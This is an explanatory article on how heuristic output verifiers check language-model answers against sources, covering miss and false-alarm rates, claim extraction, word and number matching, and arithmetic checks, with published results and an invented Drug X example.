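# Can heuristic output verifiers be trusted as a safety layer for language models?

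## What an output verifier does and how its errors are counted

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The text is mostly right, but the errors read as fluently as the rest. An output verifier is a separate program that checks a finished answer before anyone uses it, then passes, blocks or rewrites it, or escalates it to a person. The generator is the model that wrote the answer. The source is the text or data that the verifier checks the answer against, such as a drug leaflet, a contract or a set of web pages.

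A generator's output still needs checking even when the generator is given the source to work from. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites October 2026 figures from Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often their summaries add things the original lacks. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 percent, so waiting for a newer generator is not an obvious fix.

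Verifiers grew out of research on fact-checking and news summaries. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims, most of them altered versions of Wikipedia sentences, which annotators labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Studies of the time found that up to 30 percent of machine-written summaries contradicted or went beyond their articles. To detect such errors, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a classifier to tell intact article sentences from ones they had altered by swapping a number, name or pronoun, or by inserting a "not".

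The same problem arose again with retrieval-augmented generation, in which chatbots search a document collection and add the retrieved passages to the prompt before answering. *MiniCheck* (2024) combined the datasets from these fields into one public test, LLM-AggreFact, which developers still use to compare verifiers.

### From answer to verdict

A system from Leiden University has most of the usual parts of an output verifier. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) ran it on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a benchmark whose annotators marked every unsupported passage by hand.

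First, a detector model looks at each whole answer beside its source and flags it or lets it through. It flagged 916. A rule-based program then cuts each flagged answer into single factual statements, a step called claim extraction, which gave 7,926 claims. For each claim, a word-matching search picks out the most relevant source text. Another language model receives the claim and the full source and answers whether the source supports it. The score is not the answer itself but the model's relative leaning towards "yes":

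score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The system keeps claims that score 0.50 or more and repairs the rest by deleting the claim, replacing it with source text or having a model rewrite it. One claim read "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source gave the possible prison term but no arrest date, and the claim scored 0.00. Deletion removed the whole claim, including the supported prison term, while the rewrite kept "She could face 15 years in prison."

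Someone has to choose both the threshold and what happens after a failure. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, the documentation of a widely available verifier toolkit, lists these options: prompt the generator again, substitute a corrected value, drop the failing field, withhold the whole answer, raise an error, or return the answer unchanged and log the failure. A verifier that uses only the last option doesn't block any answers.

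Some claims have no counterpart in the source. In the pipeline of *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), every claim receives a verdict, a cited passage and a reason, and claims about an individual patient are automatically marked unverifiable because no guideline could settle them. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) proposes that an unknown claim should never count as supported and should instead lead to further search, a clarifying question, abstention or referral to a person. A pipeline with only two verdicts has to pass or fail these claims, and designing it to pass them builds in errors.

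### The Drug X example

An invented case makes the differences between errors easier to see. The source has three sentences:

> In one 12-week trial in adults, Drug X reduced migraine days by 2 a month. Migraine is common in pregnancy. Drug X has not been tested in pregnant women.

Five generators produce five answers.

- **A:** "Drug X gave people about two fewer migraine days a month."
- **B:** "Drug X reduced migraine days by 12 a month."
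- **C:** "Drug X has been tested in pregnant women."
- **D:** "Expectant mothers can take Drug X without worry."
- **E:** "Migraine is common in pregnancy. Drug X reduced migraine days by 2 a month."

A is a faithful paraphrase, so a good verifier passes it. B misuses the 12 from the source, which is a number of weeks. C drops the word "not", which reverses the meaning. D gives false reassurance in words that a list of forbidden phrases is unlikely to contain, and it shares almost nothing with the source except the name of the drug.

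The source supports each sentence in answer E, so a verifier that checks one claim at a time should pass it. But together the sentences suggest that Drug X is a treatment for migraine in pregnancy, and the answer omits the one fact that would prevent that reading. This is an implied claim, which readers take from the answer although no sentence states it. Whether passing E counts as an error depends on the verifier's purpose, and it does count if the verifier is meant to protect pregnant readers.

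### Grounded versus true

Nearly all the verifiers in this literature test only whether an answer is grounded, meaning that the source supports it, and not whether it is true. Kryściński and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that consistency checking compares a summary with its source "without guarantee that the information is true". In *TRUE* (2022), which brought 11 datasets under one labelling scheme, annotators' labels likewise depend only on the grounding text, regardless of facts outside it.

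An output can be faithful to its source without being true, or the reverse. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a bogus recipe for a cow egg omelette, where a summary succeeds if it faithfully conveys every step. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes a less harmless case. The podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post claiming to have won an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google's AI-written search summary named Germain as the top hot-dog eater among tech journalists. A verifier with that blog post as its source would rate the claim as fully supported.

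Conversely, an unsupported statement can be correct. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a summary that correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. In their data, more than 90 percent of the material that models added from outside the article was wrong, but that figure comes from the small models of 2020. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reported that 91 percent of 1,609 Google summaries answered the question correctly, but only 39 percent were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. The 39 percent figure is probably somewhat low, because Oumi, which builds verifiers, checked each summary against the quoted fragments of the cited pages, and Google's model may have drawn on other text.

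Inconsistent terminology makes this harder to follow. *TRUE* uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably, and *Trusted Source Alignment* notes that some researchers use "groundedness" to mean truth. The difference between groundedness and truth matters in practice in the Drug X case. Even if the drug turns out to be harmless in pregnancy, Answer D would still be ungrounded, because nobody has run the test that would justify it.

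### Heuristic versus sound

A check is sound if it never passes an output it is meant to reject. A heuristic check is not guaranteed to be sound, because it relies on a sign that usually goes with a correct answer, such as shared words or a second model's agreement.

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) had a language model judge 100 machine-written plans and compared its verdicts with those of VAL, a sound plan checker. The model approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected only one of the 55 valid ones. Today's models would surely do better on the same plans, but a higher score would not make the check sound.

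Even a sound verifier guarantees only what someone has specified. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem its author had in mind. A program that follows fixed rules can also be unsound. The survey reports a checker of mathematical answers that accepts results off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger.

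The Drug X example shows that a sound rule for ordinary prose can block faithful answers. Suppose a rule passes an answer only if each of its sentences appears in the source as an unbroken run of words. The rule is sound against new wording and blocks B, C and D, but it also blocks A, the faithful paraphrase, and passes E. Relaxing the rule to admit A means deciding which rewordings preserve meaning, and for free text, verifiers use heuristics to decide this.

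*Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves a related result about a program that must learn which of a finite number of candidate verifiers is the right one. If the program may both accept bad reasoning and reject good reasoning, it can keep its mistakes to a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If it may never accept bad reasoning, in some cases it must reject good reasoning at least once for every candidate but one, which is at least 999 times with 1,000 candidates.

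### Counting the errors

A verifier errs when it passes a wrong answer (a miss) or flags a correct one (a false alarm). Mulakkayala and colleagues report counts of both errors for their first step, the detector that flags whole answers. In these counts, an answer is wrong if annotators marked anything in it as unsupported.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 740 | 203 (misses) | 943 |
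| Correct answers | 176 (false alarms) | 1,581 | 1,757 |
| Total | 916 | 1,784 | 2,700 |

The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that get through, which was 203 of 943, or 21.5 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers flagged, which was 176 of 1,757, or 10.0 percent. The residual error rate is the share of passed answers that are wrong, which was 203 of 1,784, or 11.4 percent. With no verifier it would have been 34.9 percent. These figures overstate typical performance, because the detector was the best of five training runs, one of which produced nothing usable.

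The original papers define "positive" differently, so readers looking up these figures need to check the definition first. For Mulakkayala and colleagues, a false positive is a clean answer that the detector flags, which is a false alarm. For Gupta and Joshi, and in the planning experiment, it is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, which is a miss. Hobbs and Hinson count supported claims as positive, so their "true-negative rate" is the share of unsupported claims caught. A low false positive rate may therefore mean that few wrong answers get through, which matters for safety, or only that there are few false alarms, which are a nuisance.

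Leaderboards prefer a single number, usually balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − miss rate) + (1 − false alarm rate)]

The Leiden detector's balanced accuracy is 84.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On LLM-AggreFact, a different and mostly claim-level test, the best result that Hobbs and Hinson could find or produce by mid-November 2026 was about 79.5 percent. Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, so two verifiers with the same score can perform quite differently as safety layers. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found two such verifiers on one set of expert questions. GPT-4-turbo missed 47 percent of unsupported claims and raised false alarms on 32 percent of supported ones, while the other verifier's error rates were nearly the reverse.

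Balanced accuracy also doesn't show what share of the outputs a verifier passes are bad. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested a language-model judge on summaries chosen because earlier detectors had disagreed about them. The judge passed 74 of 396 bad summaries and flagged 27 of 203 good ones. Its balanced accuracy was 84.0, practically the same as the Leiden detector's, and its miss rate was a little lower, at 18.7 percent. Yet 74 of the 250 summaries it passed were bad, a residual error rate of 29.6 percent. The residual rate was this high because it also depends on how often the generator errs, and two in three of these summaries were bad.

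The remaining common measure, AUROC, sets the threshold aside. It is the chance that a verifier's score ranks a randomly chosen wrong item as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The claim-scoring model in the Leiden pipeline reached 0.881, which sounds comfortable. At its working threshold of 0.50 it flagged 2,584 claims, and annotators had found nothing wrong with 1,549 of them. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

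- at 0.10, it missed 254 of 1,206 unsupported claims and raised 1,098 false alarms;
- at 0.90, it missed 108 and raised 2,217.

The AUROC is the same throughout. It describes the ranking, and users live with the threshold.

### Why misses matter most, and why false alarms still matter

The two kinds of error in a safety layer affect different people. When the verifier misses a bad answer, the answer reaches the reader, who may trust it more because it has been checked, and the system has no record of the miss. A false alarm causes a delay, a needless rewrite or extra work for a reviewer, and somebody usually notices. If the pregnant reader gets answer D, nobody at the company that runs the chatbot will know until something goes wrong. This is a reason to judge a safety layer mainly by its miss rate.

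The miss rate alone can mislead, however, because a verifier that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Real systems also tend to flag too much. To evaluate a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, *MAM-AI* (2026) used a detector that caught almost everything, but between 43 and 64 percent of its flags were mistaken, often because it treated a refusal or an incomplete answer as a fabrication, so a second model had to sort them. When a verifier edits answers automatically, false alarms also damage clean answers. The Leiden pipeline altered 83.5 percent of the 176 clean answers that its detector wrongly flagged, and in deletion mode it cut an average of 2.69 claims from each one it altered.

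Hobbs and Hinson argue that false flags also teach people to ignore the checker. To reduce false flags, they count evidence against a claim only when two models agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, this combination wrongly rejected 2.7 percentage points fewer supported claims than the strictest of their models did alone, but it also caught 2.0 points fewer unsupported ones.

They do not measure how quickly reviewers start ignoring the alarms, but a simple calculation makes the worry plausible. Suppose a generator errs in only 20 of 1,000 answers and the Leiden detector's error rates still hold. The detector then flags about 16 of the wrong answers and 98 of the correct ones. A reviewer would see about six false alarms for every error the detector caught, and might well turn it off, which would raise its miss rate to 100 percent.

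## How an answer is split into claims to check

A verifier that judges a whole answer at once can miss an error, because an answer with nine correct sentences and one wrong one looks mostly right. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) compared this approach with checking claims separately, using summaries of news articles. In the first test, a small classifier that estimates whether one text supports another was given each whole summary with its article, and it missed 48 percent of the unfaithful summaries. In the second, a language model split each summary into claims and the same classifier checked every claim, with scoring that let a single contradicted claim flag the whole summary. The miss rate fell to between 0 and 4 percent, depending on which model split the summaries. However, about four in ten flagged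 summaries were actually faithful, up from one in six. The second system also searched the article in smaller pieces, so the lower miss rate can't be attributed to splitting the summary alone.

The model for most later systems was FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023. A language model breaks a text, such as a biography, into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information. A search then finds Wikipedia passages for each fact, and a language model judges whether the passages support it. The score is a simple share:

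factual precision = supported facts / all extracted facts

*FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya et al., 2025) reused 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from that work. The average biography had 31 facts, and human annotators had found support for about 20 of them. The score depends only on the list of facts, so rearranging the same facts doesn't change it, and an error missing from the list can't lower it.

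### Selecting, resolving and splitting

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a claim extractor that is easy to follow because each step has its own prompt.

Claimify first splits the answer into sentences, and a language model selects those that contain something checkable. The model drops sentences of pure opinion and removes the uncheckable parts of mixed ones, such as "iconic" in "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes".

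Next, the model looks for wording with more than one possible meaning, such as "they", "next year" or an ambiguous sentence structure. Suppose an answer credits AI with advancing "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the surrounding text mentions that A builds solar panels and B reduces water use on farms, most readers would choose the second reading, and Claimify rewrites the sentence to match. If the context doesn't make the meaning clear, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any part that was clear. This avoids checking a claim that the answer may not have made, but it leaves those sentences unchecked.

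In the last step, the model splits what remains into single statements and puts any context it inferred in square brackets. For example, a generator asked about celebrities' views on the Middle East might write "John has called for peace", which becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A reviewer can then see that the bracketed text is less certain.

It isn't obvious how finely to split an answer into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" clearly contains two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that it could be split further, down to "California exists". Finer splitting also changes the statistics. The extraction prompt used in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) includes a worked example that splits one sentence about the astronaut Michael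 Collins into eight facts. Three of them repeat his role as a pilot, with one more detail each time, so if the role were wrong, it would count as three errors.

### Three tests of an extractor

Metropolitansky and Larson judge extractors by three tests:

- **Entailment:** if the answer is true, every extracted claim must be true as well.
- **Coverage:** the claims should include every checkable detail in the answer and leave out what nobody could check.
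- **Decontextualization:** a claim should not have lost context that would change the verdict on it.

For the last test, researchers usually ask people whether a claim makes sense on its own. Metropolitansky and Larson consider this too subjective. They had a model write the fullest possible version of each claim, searched the web separately for evidence on the short and full versions, and compared the verdicts.

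The Claimify paper compares Claimify with three extractors from 2024 (VeriScore, SAFE and DnD) on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. GPT-4o did both the extraction and the grading, and the paper's authors checked samples of the grades by hand.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details covered | Claims with adequate context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
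| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

VeriScore extracts claims that almost always follow from the answer, but it leaves out 44 percent of the checkable details. DnD leaves out the fewest, but about one in nine of its claims doesn't follow from the answer, so a verifier using it would check some claims the generator never made. Claimify does well on both measures.

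### What the extractor leaves out

A verifier never checks a detail that its extractor omits, however good the later steps are. The effect on the miss rate is easy to estimate if errors are as common in the omitted details as in the rest. With Claimify's coverage, even a perfect checker would miss 12.4 percent of the wrong details. With a checker that misses one in five of the wrong claims it sees, the total is:

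miss rate = 1 − (0.876 × 0.80) = 29.9 percent

With VeriScore's coverage, the same checker would miss 55.1 percent of errors. Claimify discards vague sentences, so if errors cluster in them, its true miss rate would be higher than the estimate.

Two extractors can differ widely in how many claims they find in the same text. *WILDCLAIMS* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) ran two extractors, both using GPT-4.1, on the same 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations, excluding mathematics, coding and languages other than English. A simple prompt from Huo and colleagues found 31,108 claims, with at least one in 45.1 percent of the conversations. VeriScore found 90,797 claims, with at least one in 79.0 percent. VeriScore had the lowest coverage in the Claimify comparison, so the simple prompt presumably missed many claims.

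Many of these claims are not worth checking. Joko and colleagues give the example "Cows drink water." They labelled 100 claims from each extractor by hand and judged 40 from the first and 64 from the second worth checking. From this, they estimate that 18 to 51 percent of conversations contain such a claim. The estimate is deliberately low because it assumes at most one claim per conversation. With automatic labelling, the figure was as high as 76 percent.

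Users asked for information in only about a third of their messages, so responses to other requests contained many of the claims. A verifier that skips creative writing would miss some of these. For example, when one user asked for a fake lawsuit over two dollars, set in Ontario, ChatGPT cited a "Torture Act" that does not exist.

Filtering for claims worth checking saves work, but it can discard some that should be checked. Joko and colleagues tested two automatic filters on VeriScore's claims. One kept 91 percent of the claims that people had marked as worth checking, and the other kept only half.

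### Claims that lose their context

An extractor can also cause a miss by removing too much context from a claim. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that contains the claim "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" produces a complete sentence, but a search may then find evidence about a different Ann Jansson and lead the verifier to pass a false claim about the footballer.

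Adding "the Swedish footballer" fixes this. Also adding her date of birth and club could make the verifier flag a correct claim, because an article might confirm her medal without giving her birthday. Gunjal and Durrett therefore want each claim to include only the context needed to make its meaning clear.

One study used 812 claims from ChatGPT answers to measure how often adding too much context turns a supported claim into an unsupported one. Two prompts, one looser and one stricter, added the context. When a claim then held more than one fact, a model wrote an article that supported the original claim but left out one of the added details. With the looser prompt, 13.4 percent of all claims went from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9 percent with the stricter one. The researchers read these cases and judged that 72.5 and 43.8 percent of them really did contain too much added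 context, or about 10 and 2 percent of all claims.

Metropolitansky and Larson's results show the opposite error. For 6.5 percent of Claimify's claims, the short version passed on Google search results while the full version failed. Some of these full versions probably failed because they were overloaded, but in the other cases, checking only the short version may have missed an error. For another 7.9 percent, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one did not support the full one. They illustrate this with the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence that describes Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A page about a Miller who designs buildings would support the short claim.

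### Stated claims only

People who write extraction prompts often forbid interpretation. Oukelmoun and colleagues instruct the model to copy each claim exactly: "Do not fix, rephrase, or interpret claims." Marinescu and colleagues rule out "any information beyond what is explicitly stated". This is sensible because a language model that restates a false claim may quietly correct it, and the verifier would then pass a sentence that isn't in the answer.

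Even light editing carries this risk. Marinescu and colleagues use a second prompt to replace pronouns with names, and in one of their worked examples it changes the book title *The Edge of Something* to *The Edge of Tomorrow*. Leaving the pronouns in also causes errors. Oukelmoun and colleagues say the main bottleneck in their system is pronouns separated from the nouns they refer to, because the classifier wrongly labels the resulting claims as contradictions. They also stop at ten claims per answer. That is enough for a short summary, but VeriScore extracted an average of 12 from each ChatGPT reply in the WildClaims data.

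Oukelmoun and colleagues write that language models can bring out implicit statements, which is hard to reconcile with a prompt that tells the model not to interpret. Even if a model sometimes brought them out, the usual measurements would not show how often. In the best result of this kind, from Bouchard and colleagues, two coauthors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. They found that one claim misrepresented its answer, 13 made no sense on their own, and only three claims were missing, a recall of about 99.3 percent.

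This is far above Claimify's 87.6 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Bouchard and colleagues used 15 short, encyclopedia-style answers and counted missing claims, whereas Metropolitansky and Larson counted missing details within sentences. Neither figure covers implied claims. Bouchard and colleagues' prompt asks for the facts in each sentence, so a claim not stated in any sentence would presumably not have counted as missing.

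For the Drug X answers, an extractor that copies stated claims returns A, B and C unchanged, as one claim each. It should also return answer D, "Expectant mothers can take Drug X without worry", as one claim. If a selection step drops D because it sounds like advice, the verifier has nothing to check, and the most dangerous of the five sentences reaches the reader.

Answer E gives two claims:

- "Migraine is common in pregnancy."
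- "Drug X reduced migraine days by 2 a month."

The list omits the implied claim that Drug X is a suitable treatment in pregnancy. The verifier never compares that claim with the source, so it would pass the answer even if it checked every listed claim correctly.

The user's question might occasionally help the checker catch this. If the user had asked what to take for migraine during pregnancy, Claimify, which is given the question along with the answer, might write the second claim as "Drug X reduced migraine days by 2 a month [in pregnancy]". The source does not support that, so a good checker would flag it. An extractor that is given only the answer has no such hint unless its prompt asks it to list what readers would infer.

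## Checks that match words, numbers and patterns

The simplest way to check a claim is to look for its words and numbers in the source. This needs no language model, so it takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time and records what matched. But it compares characters, so it can miss a match when the source states the same fact differently.

### Matching words

An exact match requires the source to contain the claim character for character. This can be too strict even for very short answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited programs that grade mathematical answers. It tested them on variants known to be equivalent to the correct answer. One program rejected half of the 15,704 variants that differed in white space, while another rejected only 4.4 percent.

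Fuzzy matching tolerates small differences. A common formula takes twice the number of matching characters and divides it by the total number of characters in both texts, so identical texts score 1. This suits names and titles. In one experiment, *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that check citations, counted two titles as the same if their similarity was at least 0.85. In whole sentences, however, a tiny edit can reverse the meaning. Answer C, "Drug X has been tested in pregnant women", differs from the source only in lacking the word "not":

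similarity = (2 × 41) / (41 + 45) = 0.95

Another method ignores word order and counts how many of the answer's words occur anywhere in the source. For the Drug X answers, treating "12-week" as two words, the result is:

| Answer | Words found in the source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A (faithful paraphrase) | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| B (wrong number) | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| C (missing "not") | 8 of 8 | 100% |
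| D (false reassurance) | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| E (misleading combination) | 14 of 14 | 100% |

Word overlap flags D. But B and C score higher than A, the faithful paraphrase, so any threshold strict enough to flag them also flags A.

Pattern lists flag answers that contain forbidden wording. Suppose a medical chatbot's developers block "safe in pregnancy", "safe for pregnant women" and "no risk to the baby". Answer D, "Expectant mothers can take Drug X without worry", contains none of these phrases, so it passes. The list blocks the correct warning "Nobody has shown that Drug X is safe in pregnancy" because it contains the first phrase. Adding "without worry" to the list would catch D, but other rewordings could still pass.

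*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) measured this gap in an AI companion whose designers had told the model to avoid poetic language, including specific words. The model mostly avoided those words, but it used other sensory words 2.1 to 2.2 times as often as the human participants did. The word list was part of the model's instructions, not an output filter, but a filter built from the same list would have let the other words through.

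Patterns for numbers have similar limits. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, sort invented figures in financial summaries by how hard they are to detect. A pattern for currency amounts finds "USD 1.3 billion". The verifier has to consult the source for "3.3 billion", which has no currency. The phrase "maintained stable debt levels" is a claim about a quantity but contains no number, so a number pattern can't find it.

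### Looking up numbers

A number lookup takes each number in the answer and searches for it in the source. Answer B says that Drug X reduced migraine days by 12 a month. The lookup finds 12 in "12-week trial" and passes the answer. It checks that the number appears in the source, but not which fact the number belongs to.

Such accidental matches are rarer when a check searches less text. *Nomad* (2026), a system that writes research reports, checks each number against the sources cited near it and separately marks numbers found only in sources cited elsewhere. A narrower search like this would not help with B, because the 12 and the 2 are in the same sentence of the source.

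A verifier can also check numbers against a permitted list. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested this on explanations of credit card recommendations. A conventional program computed the recommendation, and a language model explained it and declared which numbers it had used. The verifier required each declared number to match the program's output exactly, so it rejected 2400.0 when the program had written 2400.00. It also allowed the whole numbers 0 to 3 everywhere, so under this rule "Drug X reduced migraine days by 3 a month" would pass. The verifier did not check numbers that the model used in its prose but left undeclared.

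In business documents, a label such as "Total due:" often shows what a number means. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a score for amounts extracted from documents that gives the label the most weight. They work for FlowX.AI, a company that sells such a system to businesses. Each of four signals runs from 0 to 1:

score = 0.30 × exact match + 0.40 × found beside its label + 0.15 × valid format + 0.15 × plausible size

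Take an invoice with a subtotal of €1,028.80, tax of €205.76 and a total of €1,234.56. If the model extracts the correct total, all four signals are 1 and the score is 1.00. If it swaps two digits and returns €1,243.56, the number is nowhere in the document, and only the format and size signals remain:

0.30 × 0 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.30

Răduță and colleagues use this example of swapped digits to show that the score separates real values from invented ones. The harder case is a model that returns the subtotal as the total. That number is in the document but beside the wrong label:

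0.30 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.60

The verifier would pass the output at a threshold of 0.50. The label signal lowers the score, but whether that is enough to reject the output depends on the threshold someone chooses.

### Checking the arithmetic

An arithmetic check could catch the wrong total, because €1,028.80 plus €205.76 does not equal €1,028.80. Such checks are exact, but they cover only the relationships that someone has written down. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) changed one figure at a time in the financial statements of 43 large American companies, producing 1,942 statements with errors. A program with 15 accounting rules raised no false alarms on the clean statements but caught only 52.8 percent of the errors. It caught all 738 errors that broke a link between two statements, such as a net income figure that differed between them, but only 14.2 percent of inconsistencies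 between years. At the tightest tolerance, the size of an error made almost no difference, because detection depended on whether a rule covered the altered figure.

Adding rules did not solve this. With 30 rules, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. One new rule equated capital expenditure with all cash spent on investing, which is false for any company that also buys other businesses.

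Arithmetic checks also miss figures that are wrong but consistent with each other. For example, a generated payslip passes if a made-up deduction makes it add up.

A stronger check computes the answer independently. In *FormaFin* (2026), a small language model turns financial clauses into formulas, and the verifier accepts another model's answer only if it matches the formula's result. Between 99.0 and 99.9 percent of the accepted answers were correct. This held even for a generator that answered only 24.1 percent of the questions correctly, because a wrong answer rarely matches a separately computed one by chance. The verifier wrongly rejected about 5 percent of correct answers.

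In *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model also writes a formula and an ordinary calculator evaluates it, in this case to check mortgage documents. The calculation is exact, but the formula may be wrong. A second language model checks whether the formula expresses the intended rule, so part of the check is still heuristic.

### A test on 2,700 answers

To test their approach on public data, Răduță and colleagues wrote a small program that combined exact matching, fuzzy matching and arithmetic into one score. It was not FlowX.AI's commercial product. They ran it on the same 2,700 RAGTruth test answers used for the Leiden detector described earlier. The answers came from older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and were split evenly between summaries, answers to questions and texts written from structured records. They chose the threshold on 15,090 separate training answers.

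The score's AUROC was 0.640, compared with 0.627 for exact matching alone, so the fuzzy and arithmetic parts added little. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall and the 943 wrong answers in the test.

| Type of answer | AUROC | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from structured records | 0.667 | 4.8% | about 91% |
| Summaries | 0.575 | 52.5% | about 38% |
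| Answers to questions | 0.569 | 8.8% | about 76% |
| All | 0.640 | 15.8% | about 64% |

The program's overall miss rate is lower than the Leiden detector's 21.5 percent only because the program flagged about 1,900 of the 2,700 answers, roughly twice as many as the Leiden detector did. Even so, about 19 percent of the answers it passed were wrong, compared with 11.4 percent for the Leiden detector.

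Răduță and colleagues call the score a strong signal on structured records, citing an F1 of 0.776. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught, and its maximum is 1. About 580 of the 900 answers of this type were wrong, so flagging all 900 would give an F1 of about 0.78. The AUROC of 0.667 shows that the score contains some information, but not much.

In a simulation, withholding the half of the answers with the lowest scores raised the share of correct answers among the rest from 65.1 to 76.0 percent. Exact matching alone raised it to 75.0 percent.

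Two language-model judges, which are models prompted to decide whether an answer is supported, then scored the same answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an AUROC of 0.846 and GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.843. Averaging each judge's score with the rule score made very little difference. AUROC fell to 0.841 and 0.837, while average precision, which gives more weight to the answers ranked most suspect, rose by about 0.01.

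This result partly undercuts the paper's argument that rule-based matching is a remedy for judges that share the generator's blind spots. The paper says that matching catches exactly the confident inventions that judges are worst at detecting. Răduță and colleagues report the disappointing result openly and blame simple averaging, suggesting a learned weighting or separate thresholds instead. They may be right, but they tested neither. They also do not report how many errors the rules caught that a judge had missed, which is the figure that would most directly test their argument. The test was also hard for a method designed for invoices and claim forms, since two thirds of the answers were free text.

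### Real numbers in the wrong place

Presence checks, which test whether an output contains some required item, are easy to write, and language models often write them first. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) asked models to write small sets of rules that predict whether an output is correct. The first drafts contained many presence checks. A search that revised the rules against labelled examples replaced some of these with consistency checks. On one function-calling test, the revisions raised the F1 score of GPT-5.4's rules from 30.1 to 85.1 out of 100. But the revised rules did no better than the first draft on outputs from a different generator.

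Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond fabrication* how badly a presence check can fail. They studied papers written by AI agents about their own experiments, from a public benchmark that also released the agents' files. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 158 were traceable to the right result and 45 were settings or extraction mistakes. The other 53 had no proper support, and 47 of those appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are of this kind.

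In one paper, a reported error of 0.045 was the standard deviation from a different run. In another, a fidelity of 0.9992 credited to the new method came from the baseline it was meant to beat. A "CNOT overhead multiplier" of 1.57, supposedly a measure of the extra gates a quantum circuit needs, matched only a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

A check that only tested whether a number appeared somewhere in the agents' files accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. It also accepted 88 percent of the numbers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The files contained so many numbers that almost any value appeared in them.

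Their stricter checker has three steps:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It compares the words around the reported number with the words in each entry's label and file path. The more words they share, the higher the score, with a penalty for long, generic labels.
3. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with a slightly different number. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

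The checker certifies a number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than every decoy's score, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. Both decisions matched the human labels.

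The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92 percent) were traceable. The researchers fixed its settings before labelling anything, which makes the result more credible, although both annotators were members of the team. Most of this accuracy came from comparing the surrounding words. Without the decoys, certified numbers were just as likely to be traceable, but the checker certified 18.9 percent of deliberately wrong numbers instead of 1.3 percent. The decoys therefore matter mainly when an agent invents a value that happens to occur under a plausible label.

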